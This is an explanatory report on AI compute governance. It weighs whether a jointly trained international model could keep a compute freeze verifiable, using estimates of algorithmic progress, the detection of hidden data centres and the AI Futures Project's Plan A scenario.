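# Jointly Trained International AI Models as a Way to Keep a Compute Freeze Verifiable

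## What a compute freeze is and why it gets harder to police

A compute freeze is an agreement that forbids training AI models with more computing power than a fixed limit, usually the amount used to train the leading models on the day it begins. Training methods keep improving, so a violator needs fewer chips every year to get ahead of the permitted frontier, and eventually those chips fit in a site that inspectors cannot find. One proposed remedy is for an international consortium to train a model larger than the freeze permits anyone else to train, so that getting ahead would again require a facility too big to hide.

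### Why the limit falls on computing power

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. To set them, chips repeatedly run text through the model, compare its predictions with the real continuation and adjust the weights slightly. This process is called training, and the total arithmetic it takes is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). The usual yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 of these operations a second at peak. At 40% of that peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP keeps about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days.

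That many chips are hard to hide. Even 10,000 H100s draw about ten megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, and they need enough cooling equipment to handle the heat. The chips also come from few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Treaty parties can therefore track compute through chip production and electricity use. Ideas and data, the other ingredients of a model, are harder to track because someone can carry them across a border on a laptop.

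Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and once such a file exists, no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that restraint has to happen before training, because controlling the use of a dangerous model afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

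Some laws already use FLOP thresholds to decide which AI models and developers to regulate. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers who pass 10^26 FLOP. A freeze would ban models above a threshold of this kind.

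### What a limit can count

The simplest rule caps the total FLOP of a single training run. The rule is easy to state, but enforcing it requires someone to observe the run, and some gains in ability come from other methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several: letting a model work longer on each answer, distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one), and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

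A rule can instead cap the total operations per second that one party's chips can perform. Inspectors can then count hardware without knowing what runs on it. But a party can make up for having a tenth of the chips by training for ten times as long. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Governments ultimately care about capability, and a limit can target it directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Any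 capability limit would also be hard to verify under a treaty, because inspectors can test only the models they are shown. A limit on compute gives them something more to look for, since even a hidden data centre needs a power supply.

Most treaty proposals that name a figure therefore give it in FLOP, but the figures vary widely. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a level above which training is forbidden. MIRI's draft agreement sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, set the highest, at 10^27. The chip counts below assume a 100-day training run with chips operating at 40% of peak throughput.

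| Limit on one run | H100s needed | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 290 | Ban in MIRI's draft agreement |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 | Ban in one other proposal; safety duties in the EU AI Act |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 | Reporting duties in California's SB 53 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 290,000 | Ban in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* |

The two proposals at the top also cap processing speed, at levels that differ tenfold. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10^19 FLOP a second, or 10,000 H100s at peak. At that speed and 40% use, a run would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed cap would limit training long before the cap on a run's total compute did. *Keep the Future Human* allows ten times the speed, and the same run would take under ten months.

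In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which made it clearer where today's models fall in the table. A ban at 10^27 would leave such models room to grow tenfold, and a ban at 10^24 would forbid training them again. Only a threshold near 10^26 would strictly be a freeze. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since hidden clusters might be closer to the frontier than the agreements' designers had assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, and that what matters is the compute at which dangerous abilities appear. The two points are compatible, but if the frontier takes some 29,000 chips and inspectors can expect to find unconcealed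 sites only down to roughly 10,000, a freeze starts with little margin.

### Why a fixed limit erodes

A FLOP limit assumes that a given amount of computation produces a predictable level of ability, but that level keeps changing. The main reason is algorithmic progress, which means improvements in training methods that let developers reach a given capability with less computation. The name is a little misleading, because *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that better training data may account for most of the gain.

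The standard estimate used to be that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. It came from a 2024 paper whose data ran from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining, the long first stage of training, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Even at that pace, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, according to an example in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

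A newer figure is roughly sixfold a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Any one benchmark is soon too easy to tell good models apart, so they combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each generation built to one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six. The estimate thus measures how much less computation the same score would need after a year of better methods, with some improvements from later training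 stages included.

This estimate is uncertain. One Llama generation suggests fourfold progress, another fivefold and the third twentyfold, and with statistical error the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure, though they found no strong reason to drop it.

Other methods give higher figures. MIRI found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the least compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages. Epoch AI's author guesses tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The spread matters to a treaty because, after two years, a run that once took 10,000 chips would take about 1,100 at the threefold rate, about 280 at the sixfold rate and three at the sixtyfold rate.

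For a freeze, the sixfold estimate is probably the better guide, because the very high rates describe developers catching up, who can distil from stronger models that already exist. A covert project trying to pass the frozen frontier has no stronger model to learn from, and Epoch AI observes that distillation reproduces known abilities with less compute but doesn't produce new ones. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation.

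Better hardware erodes the limit differently. It leaves the number of operations needed to train a model unchanged but performs more of them per second and per unit of electricity, so the same 10^26 FLOP needs fewer chips, less power and cooling, and a smaller building. Computing performance per dollar, one measure of the pace, improves by about 1.3 times a year, much more slowly than the methods do. The two effects multiply, and *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, combined them to project that the cost of training to a given capability would fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. Hardware is the part of the problem that a treaty can do most about. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a covert project has to make do with old or stolen ones.

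The third cause is the spread of training over many sites. Developers have preferred one large cluster because the chips must constantly exchange data, but newer methods need much less of that traffic. Rahman finds that these methods could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, without a large data centre. Scattering a run wastes some computation, but it removes the conspicuous building, so enforcement has to rely more on whistleblowers, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration rules for smaller clusters. Lowering the size at which a cluster must register makes the regime harder to run and, as Barnett notes, more intrusive.

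### How much research a freeze would leave open

A freeze might slow the invention of the better methods that erode it, because researchers need computing power to develop them. The most direct evidence is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), an earlier study by the same MIRI researcher. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the capacity of the hardware.

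The amounts are small. The transformer, the design behind current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 2.5 million times as much. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP because they only rearrange a calculation without changing its result, although testing such a rearrangement can take many chips at once.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible under either a limit equal to the compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s, which is a single server. These caps are far stricter than any freeze at today's frontier. They also cover everything a researcher computes in a given period, while a freeze restricts only the largest runs.

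The study may understate the compute that progress takes, because it counts published successes but not failed attempts, and usually leaves out the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. It also does not cover the methods that companies keep secret. But researchers under a cap would economise and look for ideas that take little compute to test. The FLOP that innovations require is also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 that needs any substantial computation will take 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably.

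A freeze at the frontier would mainly hold back ideas that pay off only in large training runs. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few such ideas at ever larger scale, a freeze would remove that part. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects the part is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, think compute matters more, and their forecast uses a model in which compute spending contributes to algorithmic progress. Nobody has watched the field work under a real freeze, so the size of the slowdown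 is a guess, though it is much less doubtful that some progress would continue.

Barnett accepts in a 2026 paper that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Research restrictions are harder to check than a count of chips. Inspectors would have to keep track of the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them about their work. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified laboratories. Interviews also depend on people doing the research. A freeze leaves existing models running, and as those models get better at AI research, inspectors learn less from talking to people.

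## How a larger joint model would make cheating detectable again

Even if governments can't stop training methods from improving, they can make cheating easier to detect by raising the capability a violator has to match. Suppose the best model that a freeze permits took 10^26 FLOP to train. With equally good methods, a covert project could match it by running about 7,900 H100s for a year, and it would need fewer chips every year after that. Now suppose an international consortium trains a joint model with 10^27 FLOP and lets every party to the agreement use it, while everyone outside the consortium stays under the old limit. To match that model in a year, the covert project would need about 79,000 H100s drawing nearly 80 megawatts, which is much harder to hide. When better methods make it possible to match the joint model from a hidden site, the consortium trains a stronger one that again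 takes a much larger site to match.

For this to work, the parties must be able to use the joint model, or at least deploy it quickly. If it were kept in storage, a government that secretly exceeded the old limit would still have the best AI in operation. The parties must also believe that the joint model is as strong as the consortium reports, since a government that thinks it is weak may still expect to gain by cheating.

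Nobody seems to have published a full design for this scheme. The closest published argument is Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the United States and China could in principle end their race by sharing each new model. But either could secretly develop a better model and share the worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory with more talent and computing power than any other, so that each government knows it is at the frontier as long as it uses the laboratory's models. Their plan includes no freeze, because they reject AI disarmament on the grounds that it would forfeit the civilian benefits. They also don't ask how large a secret project would have to be for inspectors to find it.

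In a comment on Plan A, a scenario in which governments agree to pause AI development, backslashN says the plan makes new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Permitted development then has to stay ahead of the clusters nobody watches, and the speed this requires depends on how large those clusters can be.

### What inspectors can find

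Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the first two to stay feasible even when a forbidden run needs few chips. Inspectors can check known chips one by one and, as a last resort, cut their power. So few factories make chips that governments could track every new one or halt production. A state might one day build a secret chip factory, but it would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

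Hidden chips are the weak point. If the tracking of new chips works, inspectors only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors may still not know which building a company's chips are in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Investigators could probably trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

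Satellites can find a large data centre mainly because of its cooling. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they produce ten megawatts of heat. Operators remove it with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above five to ten megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

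At a tenth of that size, a data centre can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing visible from above reveals them.

The ten-megawatt figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres from satellite images. It found every site in its sample above ten megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test shows little about sites with roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. A better program might find some of them.

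Electricity records can add to the evidence because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres also exceed ten megawatts. Records are most useful alongside images, since a building that looks normal may still use far too much power. But inspectors need the local utility's cooperation to get the records, and a hostile state would be unlikely to offer it.

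We can learn little from Clymer's test about a government that is hiding a site. Such a government could generate its own power off the grid and disconnect the training network from the internet. Eavesdroppers would then have almost nothing to intercept, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building anyway. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but only if someone places them near a site already under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site that large also needs more staff, any of whom might reveal it.

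*Is a pause enforceable?*, the researchers' own summary of their paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as the forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100s, or perhaps more if the violator conceals the site. That threshold rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well detect smaller sites. But the paper also makes inspection look easier than it would be, because it leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors and doesn't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Ten thousand H100s is a reasonable working figure for the detection floor, the smallest hidden site that inspectors can expect to find, but the true number could be several times higher or lower.

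### How much time a larger model buys

The estimate that follows is a simple calculation and not a published result. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them performs about 1.3 × 10^26. Let F be the site's yearly output and C the training compute of the frontier model. If better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by g every year, then the number of years until one year's work at the hidden site can match the frontier model is

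t = ln(C / F) / ln g

For instance, if training the frontier model took nine times as much compute as the site produces in a year, and methods improve threefold a year, the site has to wait two years. The table uses the threefold and sixfold rates of algorithmic progress.

| Training compute of the frontier model | H100s that could match it in a year with the same methods | Wait for a hidden site of 10,000 H100s, at threefold progress | Wait at sixfold progress |
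|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 7,900 | none | none |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 79,000 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | about 790,000 | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |

Making the joint model ten times larger delays the earliest possible covert run by about 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, whatever the size of the hidden site. The table shows when a covert run could begin. The run could take up to a year, so the finished model would arrive somewhat later.

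The first row roughly describes the present. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could therefore have trained many of them, given Anthropic's methods and data. But Vladimir Nesov, in the same discussion, guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put it out of the site's reach for six to ten months. Nesov also guesses that the model Anthropic has postponed training until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If that is right and a freeze began after that run, a joint model of 10^27 FLOP would be smaller than the frontier it was meant to exceed, and a tenfold lead would require more than 10^28.

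Hiding more chips would weaken the protection that a joint model gives. If a government hid 100,000 H100s, F would be ten times larger and every row of the table would take the values of the row above it. Ten separate sites with 10,000 chips each could achieve nearly the same, with some loss of efficiency from spreading the run across sites. If one project controlled all of the roughly one million chips that nobody can trace, it could perform 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, and even the joint model in the last row would give no protection. That case is very unlikely, because the missing chips probably belong to many owners, but it shows how much the scheme depends on a good count of chips at the start.

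The formula also assumes that ability follows total training compute and that the covert project trains its model from scratch. Neither is quite true. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from figures Kaplan released, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between companies are rough, but the later stages of training clearly matter a great deal. A violator with a copy of a permitted model's weights could skip pretraining and spend all its compute on those stages. The consortium would have to train its own model just as thoroughly, or a smaller one might overtake it.

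### How long the chips would last

The consortium can make its model stronger with more chips or with better methods. Suppose it uses only more chips and keeps an old training method, perhaps because its members understand it and trust the results. A run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy about 790,000 H100s for a year. A run of 10^29 would occupy 7.9 million, or 39% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count if each equals one H100. The next tenfold step would take about four times as many chips as exist. Starting from 10^26, the consortium could take three tenfold steps before it ran out of chips.

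Even a joint model trained on every chip in the world for a year would use only about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would catch up with that model 6.9 years after the start of the freeze if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or after 4.2 years if it grew sixfold each year.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates a similar ceiling for a single country. A US national project, it calculates, could pool about 27 million H100-equivalents and train a model with 1.2 × 10^29 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. New chip production would raise the ceiling. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. That stock could support a run of 10^30 FLOP, but the run would occupy nearly four fifths of the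 chips for a year and leave few to run the models people already use.

Making more chips also makes the inspectors' job harder. Their last resort for keeping new chips out of hidden sites is to have production stopped, and a consortium that needs ever larger training runs can't easily agree to that. Even a small leak could do damage, since losing one chip in a thousand from a stock of 100 million would free up enough for a hidden site of 100,000.

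The consortium could avoid the ceiling, and never need more chips, by retraining the joint model every year with 10^27 FLOP and the newest methods. Each new version would start 1.9 years ahead of the hidden site at the threefold rate, or 1.2 years ahead at the sixfold rate. This holds only if the covert project has no better methods of its own.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary developers under a freeze that limits only compute. If they may retrain at the limit whenever methods improve, the permitted frontier rises without any joint model, and a violator can pass it only by using more computation than the limit allows. Better methods make cheating harder to detect when an agreement also freezes capability, because the model a violator has to beat stays the same while beating it takes less computation. A government that wants a freeze to buy time would probably want capability frozen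 too.

The joint model restores the margin by letting capabilities keep improving, so over the long run the freeze becomes a slowdown. To stay ahead of a hidden site of constant size for many years, the strongest model has to improve as fast as training methods do. Measured in the FLOP that today's methods would need, that is threefold to sixfold growth a year. Without any agreement, growth could be much faster. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computation used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is fourfold growth a year. If that pace continued alongside better methods, the combined growth would be twelvefold to twenty-four-fold a year.

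### Whether the danger lies in being ahead

When training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of a given quality, and everyone can build a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Because the largest investors also get better models for their money, Pilz and colleagues expect them to keep their lead even as everyone else catches up with what the leaders could do before.

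An agreement that freezes capability removes the performance effect for everyone who obeys it, but the access effect continues and benefits violators. The joint model restores the performance effect for the consortium and, through it, for all the parties. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on why a covert model would be dangerous.

A covert model may be dangerous because it would put its owner ahead of everyone else. Goldstein and Salib argue that the country in second place could face annihilation in a war, and that a country falling behind has a motive to attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Even a small lead can matter a great deal in such contests. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a firm slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. If the danger comes from being ahead, the joint model helps directly. A covert model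 that only equals the old frontier gives its owner no advantage, and training one that beats the joint model requires a site that inspectors have a good chance of finding.

However, the joint model's lead should be wide. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly after a small increase in training compute, so a covert model that scored only slightly higher overall might still do something no other model could.

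A hidden site would also have few chips to run its model on. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, since the best model is of little use to a country that can run 10,000 times fewer copies than its rival. A site with 10,000 H100s would have about 0.05% of the world's frontier chips. Even with a better model, the violator would have trouble outweighing what the other parties could run, unless it could move the finished model to its declared data centres unnoticed.

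Those numbers also favour defenders using the joint model against a weaker one. They could find software flaws before an attacker does, detect intrusions automatically, or look for coordinated disinformation, and they could run many more copies at once. But Pilz and colleagues point out that such defences may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human decision, and that detecting manipulation may require reading private messages. A government with the stronger model could therefore still lack the legal authority to use it in time.

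In some fields, a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one. Even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a less capable one. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which more ability stops helping. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one would make little practical difference. If planning a particular attack has such a ceiling, a covert project will eventually reach it. The joint model's extra ability will then help only if defence against the attack has no similar ceiling.

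The case against the scheme is strongest for capabilities that are dangerous no matter who has them. Suppose such a capability takes D FLOP of training with today's methods. A hidden site can reach it after ln(D / F) / ln g years, which doesn't depend on C, the size of the joint model. If D is 10^28, a site of 10,000 H100s reaches it in 4.0 years at the threefold rate and 2.4 years at the sixfold rate. The consortium would reach it sooner, on its second tenfold step.

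The joint model might even help a covert project, because a violator who collected enough of its answers could distil them. MIRI measured developers catching up at rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a hidden site could match a joint model of 10^27 FLOP after six to nine months. Distillation wouldn't let the site surpass the joint model, so this matters much less if the danger lies in being ahead.

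Some dangerous tools take so little computation to train that a limit on frontier training would not affect them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which eight H100s could perform in about nine hours. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools for designing biological molecules could help develop weapons. A joint model would not make such training detectable, although Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

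For those capabilities, the consortium would at least give some warning. If its testers found that a joint model of 10^27 FLOP could help design a pathogen, governments would have 1.2 to 1.9 years before a hidden site could begin training an equivalent from scratch, though less if the violator could distil. Pilz and colleagues regard the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread as the period in which society can prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. A year or two might be enough to extend an existing screening system, but it would be very little time to build one. The testers would also have to find the capability, and developers have sometimes learned what a model could do only after releasing it.

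A warning helps least if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control. The consortium couldn't rely on such a system for defence, and training it would itself be risky. Pilz and colleagues add that refusing to deploy an uncontrollable model isn't enough, because more actors become able to build one as training gets cheaper. They suggest that governments may then have to restrict development directly, including through moratoria on particular areas of research. A government that worries more about losing control of AI than about a rival getting ahead has good reason to prefer a lower frontier.

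## AI 2040: Plan A, which raises the frontier with compute and restricts new algorithms

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes year by year how the United States and China could strike a deal and keep it. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Although the group worries a great deal about losing control of AI, its plan lets the permitted frontier rise for several years. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040.

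Of the proposals worked out in detail, Plan A is the closest to the joint-model scheme, since it also relies on large permitted training runs to keep hidden ones behind. But under Plan A, several companies in several countries train their own models under a common limit instead of training one jointly. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists a separate option nearer to the joint model, called "CERN for AI", in which an international project develops frontier AI and regulators keep every other project well behind. The group says nobody has publicly worked through any of the alternatives in nearly as much depth as Plan A.

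### From declared chips to superintelligence

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario. In the scenario, the US government sees in the late 2020s that AI progress is getting out of control, but fears that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. It proposes a deal designed to work even if each side cheats whenever it can. Under the deal, the few companies that design and make AI chips may sell only to licensed customers, and both governments send auditors to the factories. Investigators trace existing chips through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nearly all chips, old and new, end up in declared data centres that the other side can inspect.

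Training stops while this happens. The devices for monitoring training runs need another year or two of development, and in the meantime the data centres only run existing models. The pause lasts until the parties are confident that they can prevent theft of the new models' weights, and in the scenario training resumes in January 2030.

Companies must also publish their frontier research, including how they design and train their models, though they keep the weights. The participating countries, which the plan calls the Consortium, can forbid any method they consider too dangerous. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models under a capability limit that the United States and China raise together. People everywhere can use these models.

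In the mid-2030s, AI progress halts again, at roughly the ability of the best human experts. Guards and monitoring keep the models inside secure data centres, where huge numbers of copies work on making more powerful AI safe. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, governments give trusted AI systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although *Introducing Plan A* accepts waiting until 2100 if the AI systems advise it.

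"AI 2040: Plan A" opposes a much longer halt because it expects the agreement to break down eventually. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. The paper also expects that a university's computers could eventually train a dangerous model, and no inspection regime could rule that out.

### Why the authors add chips and not better methods

"AI 2040: Plan A" prefers to raise the frontier with more chips rather than better methods. The AI Futures Project explained why when a reader worried about the power of a secret project: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." A researcher can take a method to a covert project from memory, but the project gains nothing when a monitored data centre installs more chips.

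Suppose a permitted project can spend 1,000 units of computation on a model and a covert project can spend 10. The table shows how much computation each would have needed to get the same result with the original methods.

| Change | Permitted project | Covert project | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 100-fold |
| Ten times more permitted compute | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000-fold |
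| Methods ten times better, known to both | 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Methods ten times better, kept secret | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000-fold |

Allowing more compute widens the permitted projects' lead over a covert project without helping the covert project. If both sides learn a method that is ten times more efficient, the lead stays the same, but the covert project can train models that used to take ten times as many chips. That does little harm if the danger lies in being ahead, but it also means the covert project needs only a tenth as many chips to reach abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. Secret methods widen the lead as well as extra chips do, but only until they leak.

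AI 2040: Plan A favors having companies focus on methods that help only in very large training runs, so covert projects couldn't use them, but it lists how to encourage this as an open question.

Publishing all frontier research seems to undercut the argument, because it gives covert projects immediate access to new methods. The AI Futures Project replied to readers that publication also gives companies less reason to look for new methods, since competitors can copy whatever they find. One reader doubted this, pointing out that Google researchers published the transformer openly and that most earlier advances came from people who published freely. On a podcast, a member of the team agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

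If the Consortium forbids companies to use a published method, a covert project can still use it. In the scenario, the world's AI computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then by only 1.3 to 2 times a year until 2040. Suppose permitted training runs grew at the same pace but kept to old methods, while a covert project used published methods that improved threefold a year. The permitted runs' lead over the covert project would grow until about 2034 and then shrink. If methods improved sixfold a year, the lead would shrink from the start. Plan A therefore depends on few powerful methods being discovered at all, which is harder to enforce than a ban on using them.

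The halt in the mid-2030s also brings back the basic weakness of a freeze, which is that a covert project can keep catching up. "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that by 2040 new tools, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data, will let the parties rule out a covert project. One author thinks lie detectors that good are about two-thirds likely in such a world, so the plan can't rely on them.

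### How large a covert project could be

According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The supplement behind that figure also gives an estimate of how many chips China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating, assuming that China began a year before the deal and that both the diversion and the American search were competently run. A reader's reply to the AI Futures Project quotes the estimate as between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that inspectors find the covert project later.

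These are judgements about a future search, and the group says its members had different intuitions and remain quite uncertain. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten expected a search of public data to leave about 5% of today's frontier chips unaccounted for. Governments with access to customer records should do better, so 1.5% isn't implausible, but nobody has tested such a search against a state that had been hiding chips in advance.

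A covert project of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be 150 times the working detection floor of 10,000 H100s. But that floor is for a single hidden site, and the diverted chips could be spread over many, though inspectors would have years to look for them. If the chips were all H100s, they would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, but newer chips need less power for the same work. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very probably find even the smaller covert project in one branch of its scenario, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

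If they didn't, the permitted frontier would have to be very high. The table shows what a tenfold margin would require, assuming that chips run at 40% of peak performance and that the world stock is the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The group did not make this calculation itself.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Covert computation in a year | Permitted model with a tenfold margin | Share of world stock needed for a year |
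|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 1% |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.5% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP | 7.5% |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 14% |

The last column depends only on the share of chips that are hidden, so it would be the same if the world had fewer chips. A consortium could therefore train its first joint model on existing chips, even against the largest project in the table. Against the median project, a second tenfold step would take 75% of the world's chips. If its own methods did not improve, the consortium would need that step within about two years.

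Plan A expects more time because it considers the speed of research as well as the size of one training run. Its main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through this six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A reply defending the plan, under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. Together these figures imply that progress taking a leading company one year would take the secret project about 14, with a range of roughly 6 to 22. Astral Codex Ten also puts the wait at more than a decade.

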